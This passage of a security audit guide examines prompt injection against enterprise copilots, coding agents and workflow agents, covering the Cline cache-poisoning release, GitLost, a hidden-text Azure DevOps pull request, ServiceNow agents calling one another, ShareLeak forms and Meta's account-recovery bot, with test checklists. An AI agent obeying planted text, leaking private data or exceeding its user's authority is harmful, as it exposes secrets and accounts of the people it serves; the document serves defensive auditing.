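An executive might reasonably reply that staff have always tried to influence their bosses, by putting their best argument on the first page or catching the boss in the corridor. Human assistants have also summarized reports for centuries, with their own biases. A copilot may even make lobbying less effective in one respect, because it can read all hundred tickets, while Ava would have read ten, mostly from people she already listened to.

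The main difference is what Ava knows about her source. In the corridor, she can see that Ben is talking, and she remembers that he also complained about the last supplier. A summary can leave out his name and make several statements by one person look like the opinions of several people.

Suppose Ava starts with a 20% estimate that the supplier is seriously unreliable, and that a colleague's complaint is three times as likely if the supplier is unreliable as if it isn't. One complaint should raise her estimate to 43%, and three independent complaints should raise it to 87%. If Ben wrote three tickets out of the same frustration, the right figure is much closer to 43%. An accurate summary that mentions "three tickets" without saying that Ben wrote them all will push her towards 87%.

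Readers may also trust the summary more than they would trust Ben. Andi Ahmeti, who found the Permiso flaw, told eSecurity Planet (*AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface*) that people's learned distrust of suspicious emails "does not transfer to AI-generated summaries". This is plausible, but it is best treated as an informed guess, because Ahmeti was testing the software and Permiso's account includes no experiment on readers.

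The objection is strongest when Ava opens the tickets behind the summary, because then she can see who wrote each one and judge the writers as she always has. But she asked for a summary to save time, and checking every line against the tickets would use up the time she saved, so people normally use summaries without opening the sources. The problem gets worse when she returns to the summary months later to settle who said what, after everyone has forgotten the meeting.

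Scale also counts against the objection. A human assistant eventually learns that Ben exaggerates, and a trick that works on one assistant may fail on the next. If a whole company uses the same notetaker, a phrase that works in one meeting will probably work in the others, and colleagues can pass it on. Evron and Schneier compare this to search-engine optimisation, which means writing web pages so that search engines rank them highly. So knowing one's colleagues is still a defence, but only if the summary shows who influenced it.

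### Checks to run on a copilot

The auditor needs a web server that the company controls and a test account with an executive's level of access, filled with invented mail and files. Agents that employees build in Copilot Studio need separate checks because they may run under other accounts.

1. Log in as a junior employee and ask for restricted data, both by file name and by description. Copilot uses the same access controls as the rest of Microsoft 365, so if it provides the data, the likeliest explanation is that somebody shared the file too widely. A link that works for everyone in the company adds a file only to the indexes of people who open it. The auditor should therefore open any such links and ask again.

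2. From an outside address, send the executive's account an email about an internal project, then ask Copilot about that project. If the answer draws on the email, outsiders can influence answers about internal matters. Reddy and Gujral recommend using internal sources by default and adding external ones only when the user asks for them.

3. Put a harmless instruction in an email, a shared document and a meeting transcript, for example to include an unusual word in any summary. Test the same instruction inside a long, ordinary message, since Permiso's obvious version failed where a longer one succeeded. Then repeat the test in Outlook, Teams, Word and every other program where employees use Copilot. A refusal in one of them says little about the rest.

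4. Place an invented secret in the executive's files and test whether planted text can get it out to the company's own server. Cover images, fonts, links, newly created files and code. Look for the secret in the receiving server's log, because the company's own network monitoring may miss it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives the example of ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's research agent. The request left from the provider's servers, so it might never have appeared in the user's browser or on the company's monitored devices.

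5. Find out whether the copilot has a long-term memory, who can switch it off, and whether changes to it appear in a log. After the earlier tests, read the stored memories and start a new conversation to see whether any planted text still has an effect.

6. Measure distortion by changing one author's text and nothing else. Take a realistic set of tickets and generate many summaries with Ben's original wording, then as many with a neutral version that contains the same facts. Compare how often each set puts the supplier first:

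   Δ = share with Ben's wording − share with neutral wording

Summaries vary between runs, so a handful won't be enough. At the usual 5% significance level, about 110 summaries of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a 19-point shift, the effect that praise had in the product experiment. The same method can test the effect of position by changing the order of the tickets, and the effect of repetition by splitting one ticket into three.

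7. Take some real summaries that executives have already used and trace each main point back to its source. Count the separate authors behind it, and look for tickets or remarks that contradict it but didn't make it into the summary.

A company should repeat these tests whenever its copilot gains a new ability or source. Microsoft updates Copilot on its own servers, so the company may have to watch for announcements of new features instead of relying on its records of installed software.

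## Checking coding agents in repositories and build pipelines

A hostile email doesn't affect Copilot until its recipient asks a question, but a stranger's text in a software repository can start an agent without anyone else acting. A repository holds a project's code and the discussion around it. On a public one, anybody with a free account can open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Some projects now have agents sort and answer these. GitHub, a code-hosting company, warns in *Example*, its guide to automated maintenance, that anyone can trigger an agent run this way and that some contributors are less trustworthy than others.

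The agent runs with somebody else's credentials. It may run inside a workflow, an automated job that GitHub carries out on a temporary machine when something happens in the repository. Some workflows publish software, so they hold tokens, which programs use in place of passwords. The agent may instead run on a developer's computer, with a token that gives access to every project the developer can open.

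Microsoft (2026) found injection attempts in public repositories, aimed at agents from several vendors. One attempt hid the text in a comment that GitHub's web page doesn't display but a model receives with the rest of the issue. Another targeted a copy of a large documentation project, where an agent could search the code, read files and open pull requests in response to any new issue. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to rehearse.

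Having a maintainer (someone who looks after the project) choose which issues the agent handles helps less than one might hope. In *Copilot or Coconspirator*, the security researcher Adnan Khan describes an attack on GitHub's coding agent that began with a stranger's ordinary-looking feature request. The request also contained instructions that the maintainer couldn't see when assigning it to the agent. The agent then introduced a flaw into the build process that the stranger could exploit directly.

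### From an issue title to Cline's publishing tokens

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow that started Anthropic's Claude whenever somebody opened an issue, to look through the code and write a first reply. Cline's *Post-mortem* identifies two settings that made this dangerous. One let anybody on GitHub start Claude, and the other let Claude run shell commands, which gave it control of the build machine.

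Khan found the weakness within days. As Khan explains in *Clinejection*, the workflow copied each issue's title straight into Claude's instructions. In a copy of the repository, Khan wrote a title that led Claude, in every attempt, to install a software package from a source an attacker could control. Installing a package can automatically run a script inside it, so Claude had no chance to inspect the code first.

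The agent's own permissions looked modest. Its GitHub token let it read the code and write on issues, and the only other credential it could reach was the Claude API key. Neither let it change Cline's code or publish a release. An auditor who checked only these permissions would have expected, at worst, some vandalised issues and a stolen key.

The larger danger came from the build cache, where GitHub keeps files so that later jobs don't have to download them again. Any workflow on a repository's main branch can read and write the same cache, even if the workflow wasn't set up to use it. A job can't overwrite an existing entry, but when the cache exceeds 10 gigabytes, GitHub deletes the entries that have gone unused longest. Someone who controlled the triage job could therefore fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine entries, then save altered ones under the same names.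 GitHub had made this easier a month earlier, when it began deleting the excess immediately instead of once a day.

At about 2 a.m. UTC each night, another workflow published a test version of Cline. It loaded Cline's third-party dependencies from that cache and held the publishing tokens. If the cached files contained an attacker's code, it would run in this workflow and could copy the tokens.

The tokens for nightly test versions could also publish production versions. Two of the registries that distribute Cline tie a token to the publisher, and Cline published both versions under one identity. The third, npm, ties a token to a package, and Cline used one package for both. Cline told Khan that production releases needed a maintainer's approval, but that rule applied only within Cline's own workflow, and anyone with the nightly token could publish without using that workflow.

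| Stage | What the issue's author could cause |
|---|---|
| Open an issue | Text in the agent's instructions |
| Triage agent | Commands on a temporary machine |
| Shared cache | Altered files in later builds |
| Nightly workflow | Use or theft of the publishing tokens |
| Registries | A new release on developers' computers |

The path test can cover such a chain if the map treats build jobs like an assistant that saves notes, and passes writers along. For any job j, with or without AI, and any sources s and t:

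W(s, u) and j reads s and j writes t ⇒ W(t, u)

The triage agent reads issues and can write to the cache, and the nightly workflow reads the cache and writes to the registries. Applying the rule twice therefore makes every GitHub user a possible author of Cline's releases. The rule is pessimistic, since a job that only counts issues gives the people who write them almost no influence over its output. But applying it would have revealed this path, in which only the first step involves a language model.

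### The unauthorised release

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. Khan made three more attempts over the next five weeks, including a message to Cline's chief executive, but received only a ticket number. Khan published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflows within 30 minutes.

It also began replacing its credentials. On 10 February, an anonymous emailer claimed to Khan that they had working tokens for npm and for Open VSX, another of the registries. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every old token, but its staff had deleted the wrong npm token. They had checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but the exposed one wasn't listed there.

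At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only addition was a script that installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent. Cline published a clean version just under eight hours later and then revoked the right token. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the release did not affect Cline's code editor extensions, which are separate products.

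The most direct measure of its reach is a count by StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm, of roughly 4,000 downloads in those eight hours, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The figure of about 90,000 in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* is the tool's normal weekly downloads, as reported by the security company Socket. That rate averages about 4,300 downloads every eight hours, which is consistent with StepSecurity's count. Fewer than 4,000 people may have been affected, because automated systems download packages too.

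StepSecurity's software flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. The damage was small mainly because whoever held the token chose to install something Cline considers harmless. The same script could have installed malware.

No one has yet confirmed how that person got the token. Cline explains how an attacker could have taken it through the triage agent, but does not say that anyone did. Khan tested only the first step, in a copy of Cline's repository, and never attacked the original.

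Somebody probably tampered with Cline's cache before the flaw became public. Several of Cline's nightly jobs failed in an unusual way between 31 January and 3 February. Khan, who had published a cache-poisoning tool, recognised the failures as a sign of its use. Khan calls the triage agent the most obvious way in, but says it's unclear whether the intruder used it. The AI Incident Database likewise describes the exploitation as having "reportedly" happened. An auditor who cites the case should therefore describe prompt injection as the most likely first step, not as a confirmed one.

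An intruder wouldn't have needed Khan's report to learn about the misconfiguration in Cline's workflow. Khan notes that Aikido Security's PromptPwnd research publicly describes that exact misconfiguration.

### GitLost

Noma Security disclosed a leak on 6 July 2026 that took far fewer steps. It involved GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product in preview since February. Teams write instructions in plain English for an agent, which responds to events in a repository. GitHub expected hostile text, and its *Under the hood* (2026) describes a design that keeps secrets away from the agent and vets everything the agent writes.

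*GitLost* describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. Its agent could read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones, and post a comment. Levi wrote an issue that looked like a sales executive's notes after a customer meeting. It included a question about a file in a private repository, and the agent answered it in a public comment.

Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) states that both repositories belonged to Noma, so nobody lost real data. The leaked file was two lines long. Expert Insights also reports that the model refused the request when it appeared alone but complied when a linking word made it look like part of an existing task. The article attributes the refusal to GitHub Copilot, but the settings that mcp.directory's *GitLost* copied from the test specify Claude Opus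 4.6, so it isn't certain whose training the linking word bypassed.

Levi writes that an attacker only had to open an issue and wait, which is true if the organisation assigns new issues automatically or its workflow starts when an issue opens. According to mcp.directory, the researchers assigned the issue themselves in the published test. Levi reports that other triggers worked the same way.

The agent had a read-only token and was allowed to write only one comment. But as mcp.directory points out, that limit covered the number of comments, not their contents. Ava's company has the same problem with its ticket replies, which everyone may send but which could contain payroll figures.

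GitHub also offers integrity filtering, which removes text from insufficiently trusted authors before the model sees it. It is unclear whether the filter screened Levi's issue. The workflow included the filter, but GitHub fills in the minimum trust level and the list of permitted repositories at run time, and the published settings don't show those values. The list can't have excluded the private repository, because the agent read it.

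The issue also reached the model. The trust level may have been low, or the filter may have treated the author as trusted because Noma owned the repository. The filter may also never have checked the issue, since GitHub applies it to content that the agent fetches with its tools and might not apply it to text that a workflow pastes directly into the instructions. So mcp.directory goes beyond this evidence when it counts the filter among the active defences that failed.

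Several developers objected that the fault was Noma's. The workflow's declared permissions covered only its own repository, and the agent could reach the private one because the researchers had given it a separate, broader token, which GitHub's documentation already advised against. In reply, mcp.directory argues that any demonstration has to create the conditions it is meant to demonstrate. That's fair, but it means GitLost shows what a broad token allows and is only weak evidence of a defect in GitHub's code. Expert Insights calls the workflow misconfigured, which is more accurate than Noma's phrase, "critical prompt injection vulnerability".

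Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing, as SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) confirms. It proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, GitHub had not added the note when the story ran in July, and it didn't answer questions from The Register, a technology news site. GitHub hadn't changed its code by then either.

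In *‘GitLost’ Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi attributes the leak to a mismatch between where an agent has permissions and where its input comes from. A Hacker News commenter quoted by mcp.directory concluded that an agent should never have permissions that the person writing to it lacks. Under that rule, the agent would have had only a stranger's access when it answered Levi's issue and would not have leaked the private file.

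### A pull request that borrows the reviewer's token

Two weeks later, on 21 July 2026, Manifold Security published an attack on users of Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and managing projects. In this attack, the agent belonged to a developer reviewing someone else's work (Underhill, 2026, *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*).

An attacker opens a pull request whose description includes text that the web page does not display. The reviewer sees a small change with a tidy explanation and asks a coding agent to check it. The agent receives the full description, follows the hidden instructions, and uses the reviewer's token to look through other projects. It then posts what it finds on the pull request, where the attacker can read it. *Invisible Ink* (2026) reports that Manifold confirmed the whole sequence on two agents and that Microsoft acknowledged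 the report. Microsoft had already built a safeguard against such text, but it did not block this attack.

This case is the closest of the three to the route from Ben's ticket to Ava's permissions. If a company's repositories are private, the attacker must be someone who can already open a pull request, such as an employee or contractor. Suppose Ben can propose corrections to the company's help pages, and Dana reviews them with her agent. Dana's token gives access to the project that contains the payment software, which Ben can't open. As with Ava's payments, only Dana's name would appear in the log.

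### How the three cases differ

| | Cline | GitLost | Azure DevOps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could write the text | Any GitHub user | Anyone able to open an issue | Anyone able to open a pull request |
| Whose authority acted | The triage workflow, then the holder of the publishing tokens | A token covering several repositories | The reviewing developer |
| Where the effect landed | Computers that installed Cline | A public comment | The attacker's pull request |
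| What happened | A real unauthorised release, by an unconfirmed route | A test on Noma's own repositories | A test on two agents |

Showing hidden text to people would help in the Azure DevOps case, because a reviewer is there to notice it. It would not have prevented GitLost, where the question was already visible and the agent replied without waiting for anyone to read it. In Cline's case, the harmful instruction did not need to be hidden either, because it could go in the issue's title.

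The choice of run-as identity is also different for Dana's agent. A workflow that answers strangers should have only a stranger's access. Dana's agent already runs as its user, which exposes her. If it could open only what both Ben and Dana may read, it could still review Ben's correction to a help page but not open the payment software. That access is enough for most reviews, but it would be too narrow when Dana has to compare Ben's change with code he isn't allowed to see.

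GitLost and the Azure DevOps attack each finish within one agent run, so a complete record of that run would show an investigator the damage. In the attack Khan describes, the triage agent stops within minutes, and the tokens are stolen hours later during a nightly job that involves no AI. A complete record of the agent's run would show an odd package installation but nothing about publishing.

It's hard to say how many organisations are exposed. mcp.directory says only that the number combining a broad token with an agent open to public issues is "more than zero". Microsoft's findings show that attackers are looking for such agents, but not how often they succeed. A company can count its own exposed agents, because most of the relevant settings are in files it can search.

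### Checks to run on repositories and pipelines

An auditor should run the active tests in a copy of the repository, as Khan did, with fake secrets. Filling a real cache or publishing a real package could disrupt other people's work.

1. Search the workflow files in every repository for steps that start an AI model, and include forks and experiments. For each one, fill in the same four lists as for any other system, and add the event that starts the agent and who can cause it. Deal first with any agent that an outsider can start and that can also run commands, read another repository or post in public. Look for settings like Cline's, which allow people without write access to start the agent.

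2. From an account with no special access, open an issue that contains a harmless instruction like those in the copilot tests. Try the title, the body, a comment and text that the web page doesn't display. Then put the same instruction in the middle of an ordinary list of questions, since Noma's request failed alone and succeeded in company.

3. Find out what each token can really reach. The permissions in the GitLost workflow listed one repository, while a separate token opened more. Create a private repository containing an invented phrase and see whether the agent's job can retrieve it. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* recommends restricting the agent's GitHub tools to the current repository. *GitHub Agentic Workflows* reports that these workflows can now run on GitHub's built-in token, so a team no longer needs to create a personal one for them.

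4. List everything the agent's job can write that another job later reads. Besides caches, this may include build files, packages, and machines that stay on between jobs. Save a marker from the agent's job and look for it in the job that publishes releases. Khan advised Cline to stop using caches in any job that holds publishing credentials, and Cline has done so.

5. For each publishing credential, work out the most important thing its holder could release. If the token for test versions can also publish to customers, give test versions a separate name and account. Cline has replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular workflow run and issues a signed record of it. A thief can no longer take a token away and use it a week later. But altered code inside the publishing job could still publish during that run, and the signed record would be accurate,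 so this does not replace the check on shared files.

6. Test developers' own agents as well as the automated ones. Have a junior account open a pull request with a hidden, harmless instruction to fetch a marker from another project, then ask a senior developer to review it in the usual way. Look for the marker in the agent's log as well as in its comments, since an agent may read the file and then decide not to post it. Repeat this with every coding agent the company allows.

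7. Set an alert for any agent that reads a repository other than the one where its task began, as mcp.directory recommends. The log has to distinguish an agent's requests from those its user makes by hand, or Dana's own work will hide them. Somebody should also look into build failures that have no obvious cause, which were the first visible sign of trouble at Cline.

8. Revoke a credential, then try to use it. Cline relied on a management page and was wrong for eight days. It now tests the credential itself.

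9. Send a trial report to the company's published security address and time the response. Cline's triage workflow was open to strangers for 50 days, and 39 of those came after Khan had reported it.

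## Checking workflow automation and agents that call other agents

Support desks have the same weakness as public repositories, because people with little access write text that software acts on. Workflow platforms such as ServiceNow and Microsoft's Copilot Studio let employees connect agents to tickets, web forms and customer messages, often without writing code. Some of these agents run only when an employee starts them, and others start as soon as a form arrives. Many can pass part of a task to another agent with different tools, so an auditor can't judge an agent by its own tools alone.

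### A ticket that reached a second agent

ServiceNow's Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of whoever starts them. In November 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni published an experiment showing how much a user with almost no access could do under that arrangement.

Costello put two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents on a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One read incident tickets and sorted them into categories. The other could read, create and update many kinds of record, including tickets. Costello then created a user who could create new tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, and chose one existing ticket as the target. The access-control lists stopped the new user from opening the target directly.

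The attack then went as follows:

1. The user created a ticket with instructions in its description. They told any agent reading it to copy the target ticket's description into the new ticket before doing anything else, and to look for another agent if it couldn't do so alone.
2. The administrator set the first agent to work on the new ticket.
3. The first agent followed the description, and ServiceNow's software passed the copying to the record-management agent.
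4. The second agent read the target and wrote its contents into the new ticket, using the administrator's permissions.
5. The user opened the new ticket, as its owner was entitled to, and read the restricted text.

In other tests, Costello used more complex text to make an agent give a malicious user the administrator role. Where the system could send email, an agent also emailed the contents of records out of the system. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was turned on throughout.

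Nobody had deliberately connected the two agents. ServiceNow has a feature called agent discovery, which finds another agent when the first can't finish a task alone. It depends on three settings, and all three allowed it by default:

- The language model has to support discovery, and both of the models that customers could choose did.
- The agents have to belong to the same team. ServiceNow automatically put agents in one team if they served the same chat assistant.
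- The second agent has to be discoverable, and ServiceNow marked every agent that way on publication.

An administrator who published a harmless ticket reader in March and a record manager in June could therefore have connected the two without knowing it. According to Costello, most administrators don't know there is software that matches agents to tasks.

ServiceNow told Costello that all this was intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the settings more clearly. Costello told The Hacker News that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI", so customers have to change the settings themselves rather than wait for a patch. AppOmni sells software that monitors agents for this kind of behaviour, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. But any customer can look up the settings and repeat the test. Costello doesn't report how often the planted text worked, and ServiceNow's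 models may have become more resistant since.

The experiment affects how an auditor should draw the map. Reading has to count as an action. The user was presumably allowed to edit the new ticket, so a map that listed only changes to records would have shown nothing wrong. The auditor also has to give each agent the tools of every agent it can reach. Let T(h) be the tools of agent h, and let R(g) contain agent g and every agent that g can pass work to, directly or through others. Then:

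Actions available from g = the union of T(h) for all h in R(g)

Suppose a company has ten agents, each with one source and one action. If they can't call each other, the map has 10 paths from a source to an action. If all ten can call each other as a single team, it has 100, and if they are split into two separate teams of five, it has 50. AppOmni recommends small teams, each limited to the agents that one task needs. How the company divides the agents matters more than the total number of paths, because the agent that reads strangers' tickets shouldn't share a team with one that can change user roles.

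### Agents that keep their builder's credentials

In Copilot Studio, the person who builds an agent chooses whose credentials each tool uses. Microsoft calls this person the maker.

Letting every user of an agent share its maker's credentials often looks like a sensible fix. In a January 2026 post on Microsoft's support forum, Duffy (2026) described wanting colleagues to get answers from ServiceNow through an agent. Duffy had read-only access to the data and thought that was enough for everybody. The agent worked for colleagues once Duffy selected "maker-provided credentials". Read-only access limits the possible harm to disclosure, but ServiceNow would no longer check what each colleague was allowed to see.

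Sources disagree about whose credentials a new tool uses by default. Obsidian Security, which sells security software, says it uses the maker's. In its February 2026 list of common mistakes, Microsoft calls the maker's credentials the default for "certain tools", then says a few lines later that Copilot Studio uses the end user's credentials by default. Both of Microsoft's statements could be true if a few tools are exceptions. Duffy's experience fits this reading, because Duffy had to switch the ServiceNow tool to the maker's credentials.

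According to Microsoft's current documentation, makers may by default choose either the user's credentials or their own, but it doesn't specify which a new tool starts with. Most likely, most tools start with the user's credentials, some start with the maker's, and a maker can switch between them unless an administrator has removed the choice. Copilot Studio warns makers who switch to their own credentials. The warning may catch an accident, but it probably wouldn't stop someone like Duffy, who was looking for this setting.

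Microsoft has been working on two controls for administrators. The first removes the option to use makers' credentials, and Microsoft has repeatedly postponed its general release. The date is 19 September 2025 in Handsontek's *Microsoft Copilot Studio*, a copy of an early notice, 30 October 2025 in a later notice copied by itelio, and 25 August 2026 in another itelio copy. In July 2026, Microsoft's product roadmap (2026) still listed the control as "in development", although a preview was due in September 2025 and the documentation already explained how to use it.

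The second control would detect agents that rely on a maker's credentials and stop people from sharing those agents. In a separate roadmap entry, Microsoft (2026) planned a preview for July 2026 and general release for September. Both release dates have now passed, but after so many delays, a roadmap date is poor evidence that a company has the control. An administrator should look for both settings in the company's own admin centre. According to the notices, the first is off by default.

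Once turned on, the control immediately affects every agent in the chosen environment, Microsoft's term for a container for agents and their data. It also blocks stored API keys. Agents in other environments keep their old settings unless the administrator applies the control to a group that includes them.

### Forms that start an agent

An agent that starts when someone submits a form has no signed-in user, so it probably runs on credentials its maker stored. Anyone who can fill in the form can then steer an agent that has the maker's access.

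Capsule Security found a flaw of this kind in Copilot Studio on 24 November 2025 and named it ShareLeak. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes the attack. The attacker typed instructions into an ordinary field of a SharePoint form, such as the comments box. Copilot Studio joined the field's contents to the agent's own instructions, and the agent followed the attacker's text. The agent looked up customers' names, addresses and phone numbers in connected SharePoint lists, then emailed them to the attacker.

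Two safeguards failed to stop this, according to *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026). Microsoft's safety check flagged the request as suspicious, but the data still left. Software that monitors for sensitive data leaving the company did not react, because the agent used an Outlook action it was allowed to use.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on 15 January 2026 and disclosed it a week later as CVE-2026-21520. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates its severity 7.5 out of 10 and states that an attacker could exploit it without an account or any action by a user. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no known exploitation as of 24 January. Customers had nothing to install, since the software runs on Microsoft's servers.

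An earlier case suggests that the fix does not make it safe to connect a public form to a customer list and an email tool. In 2025, the security company Zenity built a replica of a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had made with Copilot Studio. A single email made the replica reply with customer data. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) professes an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports but calls this one "sobering". Microsoft responded within two months. Zenity wrote in an article for the Cloud Security Alliance that that fix seemed to consist mainly of a filter for injected instructions. By November, Capsule could get the same kind of data out through a form, even though a safety check had flagged a problem.

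Capsule found a similar problem in Salesforce's agents. The text again arrived through a public form for potential customers, like the one Noma Security used in 2025. Salesforce had responded to Noma's attack by restricting the web addresses its agents could contact. Capsule's text had the agent email the data instead, and the testers found no limit on how many records it would send.

It's unclear whether Salesforce has closed this route. CISO Whisperer's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that both companies fixed their flaws, but the account that describes the failed safeguards cites Capsule as saying Salesforce had closed only the web-address route. Salesforce called the leak "configuration-specific" and pointed to an optional setting that requires a person's approval, which suggests customers still bear some responsibility. Companies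 that use these agents should test their own forms.

### Instagram's account recovery tool

An account recovery tool can't run with its user's permissions, because the user can't log in. It has to use the company's authority over accounts, as a shared service account would. In March 2026, Meta announced that its AI support assistant would be able to reset passwords on Facebook and Instagram, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*.

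Between 17 April and 31 May, people used this assistant to take over other people's Instagram accounts without needing hidden text or a second agent. Willison (2026) describes a video in which someone gives the assistant a target's username and asks it to link a new email address. Meta's system then sent a password reset link to an address that had never belonged to the account. Anyone with the link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity.

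Meta reported that 20,225 people were affected, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the company counted people whose password the tool had reset, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account an outsider had probably entered. The figure is a maximum because some of these people may have been recovering their own accounts. It leaves out anyone whose password a stranger reset but whose two-factor authentication then blocked the login.

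Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) warned users that an intruder might also have entered Facebook or Threads accounts connected to the stolen Instagram account. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* lists the Obama White House account among the victims. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that Meta confirmed that hack but disputed that the hacker used this method.

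Meta says in its letter that the support tool "worked properly" and blames a bug in separate code that should have compared the new address with the one on file. Willison blames the decision to let a support bot hand over an account in one step, and thinks the case hardly counts as prompt injection. Both explanations are useful, but Meta's description of the tool is too generous, because a recovery tool includes the code that carries out its actions, and this one gave strangers control of accounts. Still, Meta is right that an ordinary comparison of the two addresses would have prevented the takeovers, however easily the model accepted the request.

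That comparison also blocks owners who have lost access to their old mailbox. A company that wants to help them needs another way to check who they are, and attackers will try to get past that check too.

Meta turned the tool off the day it discovered the problem and cancelled the unused links. It told Nebraska it would fix the check before relaunching the tool. The same weakness can appear in much smaller systems. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* describes a travel agent that researchers built in Copilot Studio. A simple prompt made it disclose several customers' records, including card details, and the researchers could also get it to book a free holiday.

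### How a chain of agents loses the author

In Meta's case, the person who asked was also the one who gained access. When agents call each other, the person who gains access may have written only a few lines at the start of the chain. For example, Ava might ask an agent to sort the week's tickets, and Ben's ticket might lead that agent to ask a second agent for help.

| Step | What the next step receives | Name a typical log would attach | Who influenced it |
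|---|---|---|---|
| Ben writes a ticket | The ticket | Ben | Ben |
| Ava asks the first agent to sort tickets | Ava's request and the ticket | Ava | Ava and Ben |
| The first agent asks for help | A message from the first agent | Ava, or the first agent | Ava and Ben |
| The second agent changes a record | A tool call | Ava, or a service account | Ava and Ben |

The ticket system records that Ben wrote the ticket, but the link to him is lost when the first agent writes its own message. The second agent receives a request from another agent on its team, and the request doesn't have to mention Ben. The first agent may also have reworded Ben's point, so an investigator who searches the second agent's log for phrases from the ticket could find nothing.

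A complete record would treat messages as Buckley and Schroeder de Witt treat copied documents. Each message would list everyone who may have influenced the previous one, plus everyone who can write to a source the agent read. Most logs instead keep one name, determined by the run-as identity. ServiceNow's default would record Ava, as would a token that passes her identity from agent to agent, but neither would record Ben. If the second agent runs on a service account, its log may not even name Ava.

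Copying text can also remove the restrictions on who may read it. In Costello's experiment, the restricted ticket and the ticket that received the copy had different permissions, and ServiceNow enforced the correct set on each. But the copied text did not keep the original restriction, so the user could read it in the new ticket.

A chain can also combine permissions that no single person has. If Ava's assistant runs with her permissions, her sessions contain six of the nine amplifying paths in the earlier example, and none of the six ends in merging code. Suppose Dana builds a merging agent with her own credentials and shares it with the company. If Ava's assistant can call that agent, all nine paths are open in Ava's session, including the one from her own finance folder to a merge. Neither the assistant nor the agent has gained any permissions, so an auditor who checked them separately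 would miss the three extra paths.

### Checks to run on automations and chains

The auditor should use a test copy of the platform where possible, with invented records and an email address that the company controls.

1. List every event that can start an agent and everyone who can cause it. Include public forms, shared mailboxes and chat widgets. Then put a harmless instruction in each free-text field, since ShareLeak used an ordinary comments box, and see whether it changes what the agent does.

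2. Check the credentials of every tool, without assuming any default. Microsoft provides ready-made searches for published agents that use their makers' credentials, for external tools connected in the same way, and for unused connections that still hold them. For each result, log in as a junior employee and ask the agent for a test record that only its maker can open.

3. Before blocking makers' credentials, list the agents that start on a schedule or after an event, because the block will stop them. Look at who depends on each one and decide what account it should use instead. Afterwards, try to add a tool with a maker's credentials in every environment, since the block may cover only some of them.

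4. Draw an arrow from each agent to every agent it can call, and follow the arrows to the end. In ServiceNow, check which agents share a team, which are discoverable, and whether the chosen model supports discovery. Confirm too that nobody has switched on the override that makes all of an agent's tools run without approval if any one of them does. Repeat this whenever somebody publishes an agent, because publication can add new arrows automatically.

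5. Repeat Costello's experiment. Put an invented phrase in a restricted ticket, and have an account that can only create tickets plant a request for it. Then ask an agent to sort the new ticket from a test account with an administrator's access. Look for the phrase in the junior account's tickets and in outgoing mail, and check whether any user's role has changed. Leave the platform's injection protection on, because the question is whether the path works in normal use.

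6. Test the code behind every powerful action without the model. For account recovery, call the function directly with a username and an email address that don't belong together. It should refuse. Do the same with a customer number that doesn't match the session, a refund to an unfamiliar bank account, and any other action where the person asking could name someone else's property. Then put the same request to the agent in plain words, as Instagram's attackers did.

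7. Find every agent that can choose an email's recipient. Microsoft has searches for agents that let the model fill in the address and for agents that send mail outside the company. Have each agent send an invented customer record to the test address, and see whether the company's data-loss software raises an alarm. If it treats the agent's email action as approved business, it may miss a real leak.

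8. Pick a few completed actions and trace them backwards. For each one, try to name everyone whose text any agent in the chain had read by then, including agents that only passed the task along. If the trail ends with the person who started the first agent, note where the earlier names disappeared. The company can't yet check those people's permissions at that point.

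## Cutting the system's authority and filtering its inputs

A company can close many of the paths on its map without recording whose text influenced which action. It can change whose permissions each tool call uses, remove tools, hold the agent's writes for review, and screen the text that reaches the model. Permissions should come first because they limit what an agent can do after somebody has steered it, while screening only makes the steering less likely to work.

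### Running tools as the user

When Dana builds an agent on her own account and shares it, Ben gains her right to merge code. A user-delegated token prevents this by making each tool call carry the identity of the person using the agent. Microsoft calls the method "on behalf of". It uses OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to accounts. If Ben asks an agent for payroll data, it works like this:

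1. Ben signs in, and the company's identity service issues a token that names him and is valid only for the agent.
2. The agent sends that token back to the identity service and asks for one that the payroll system will accept.
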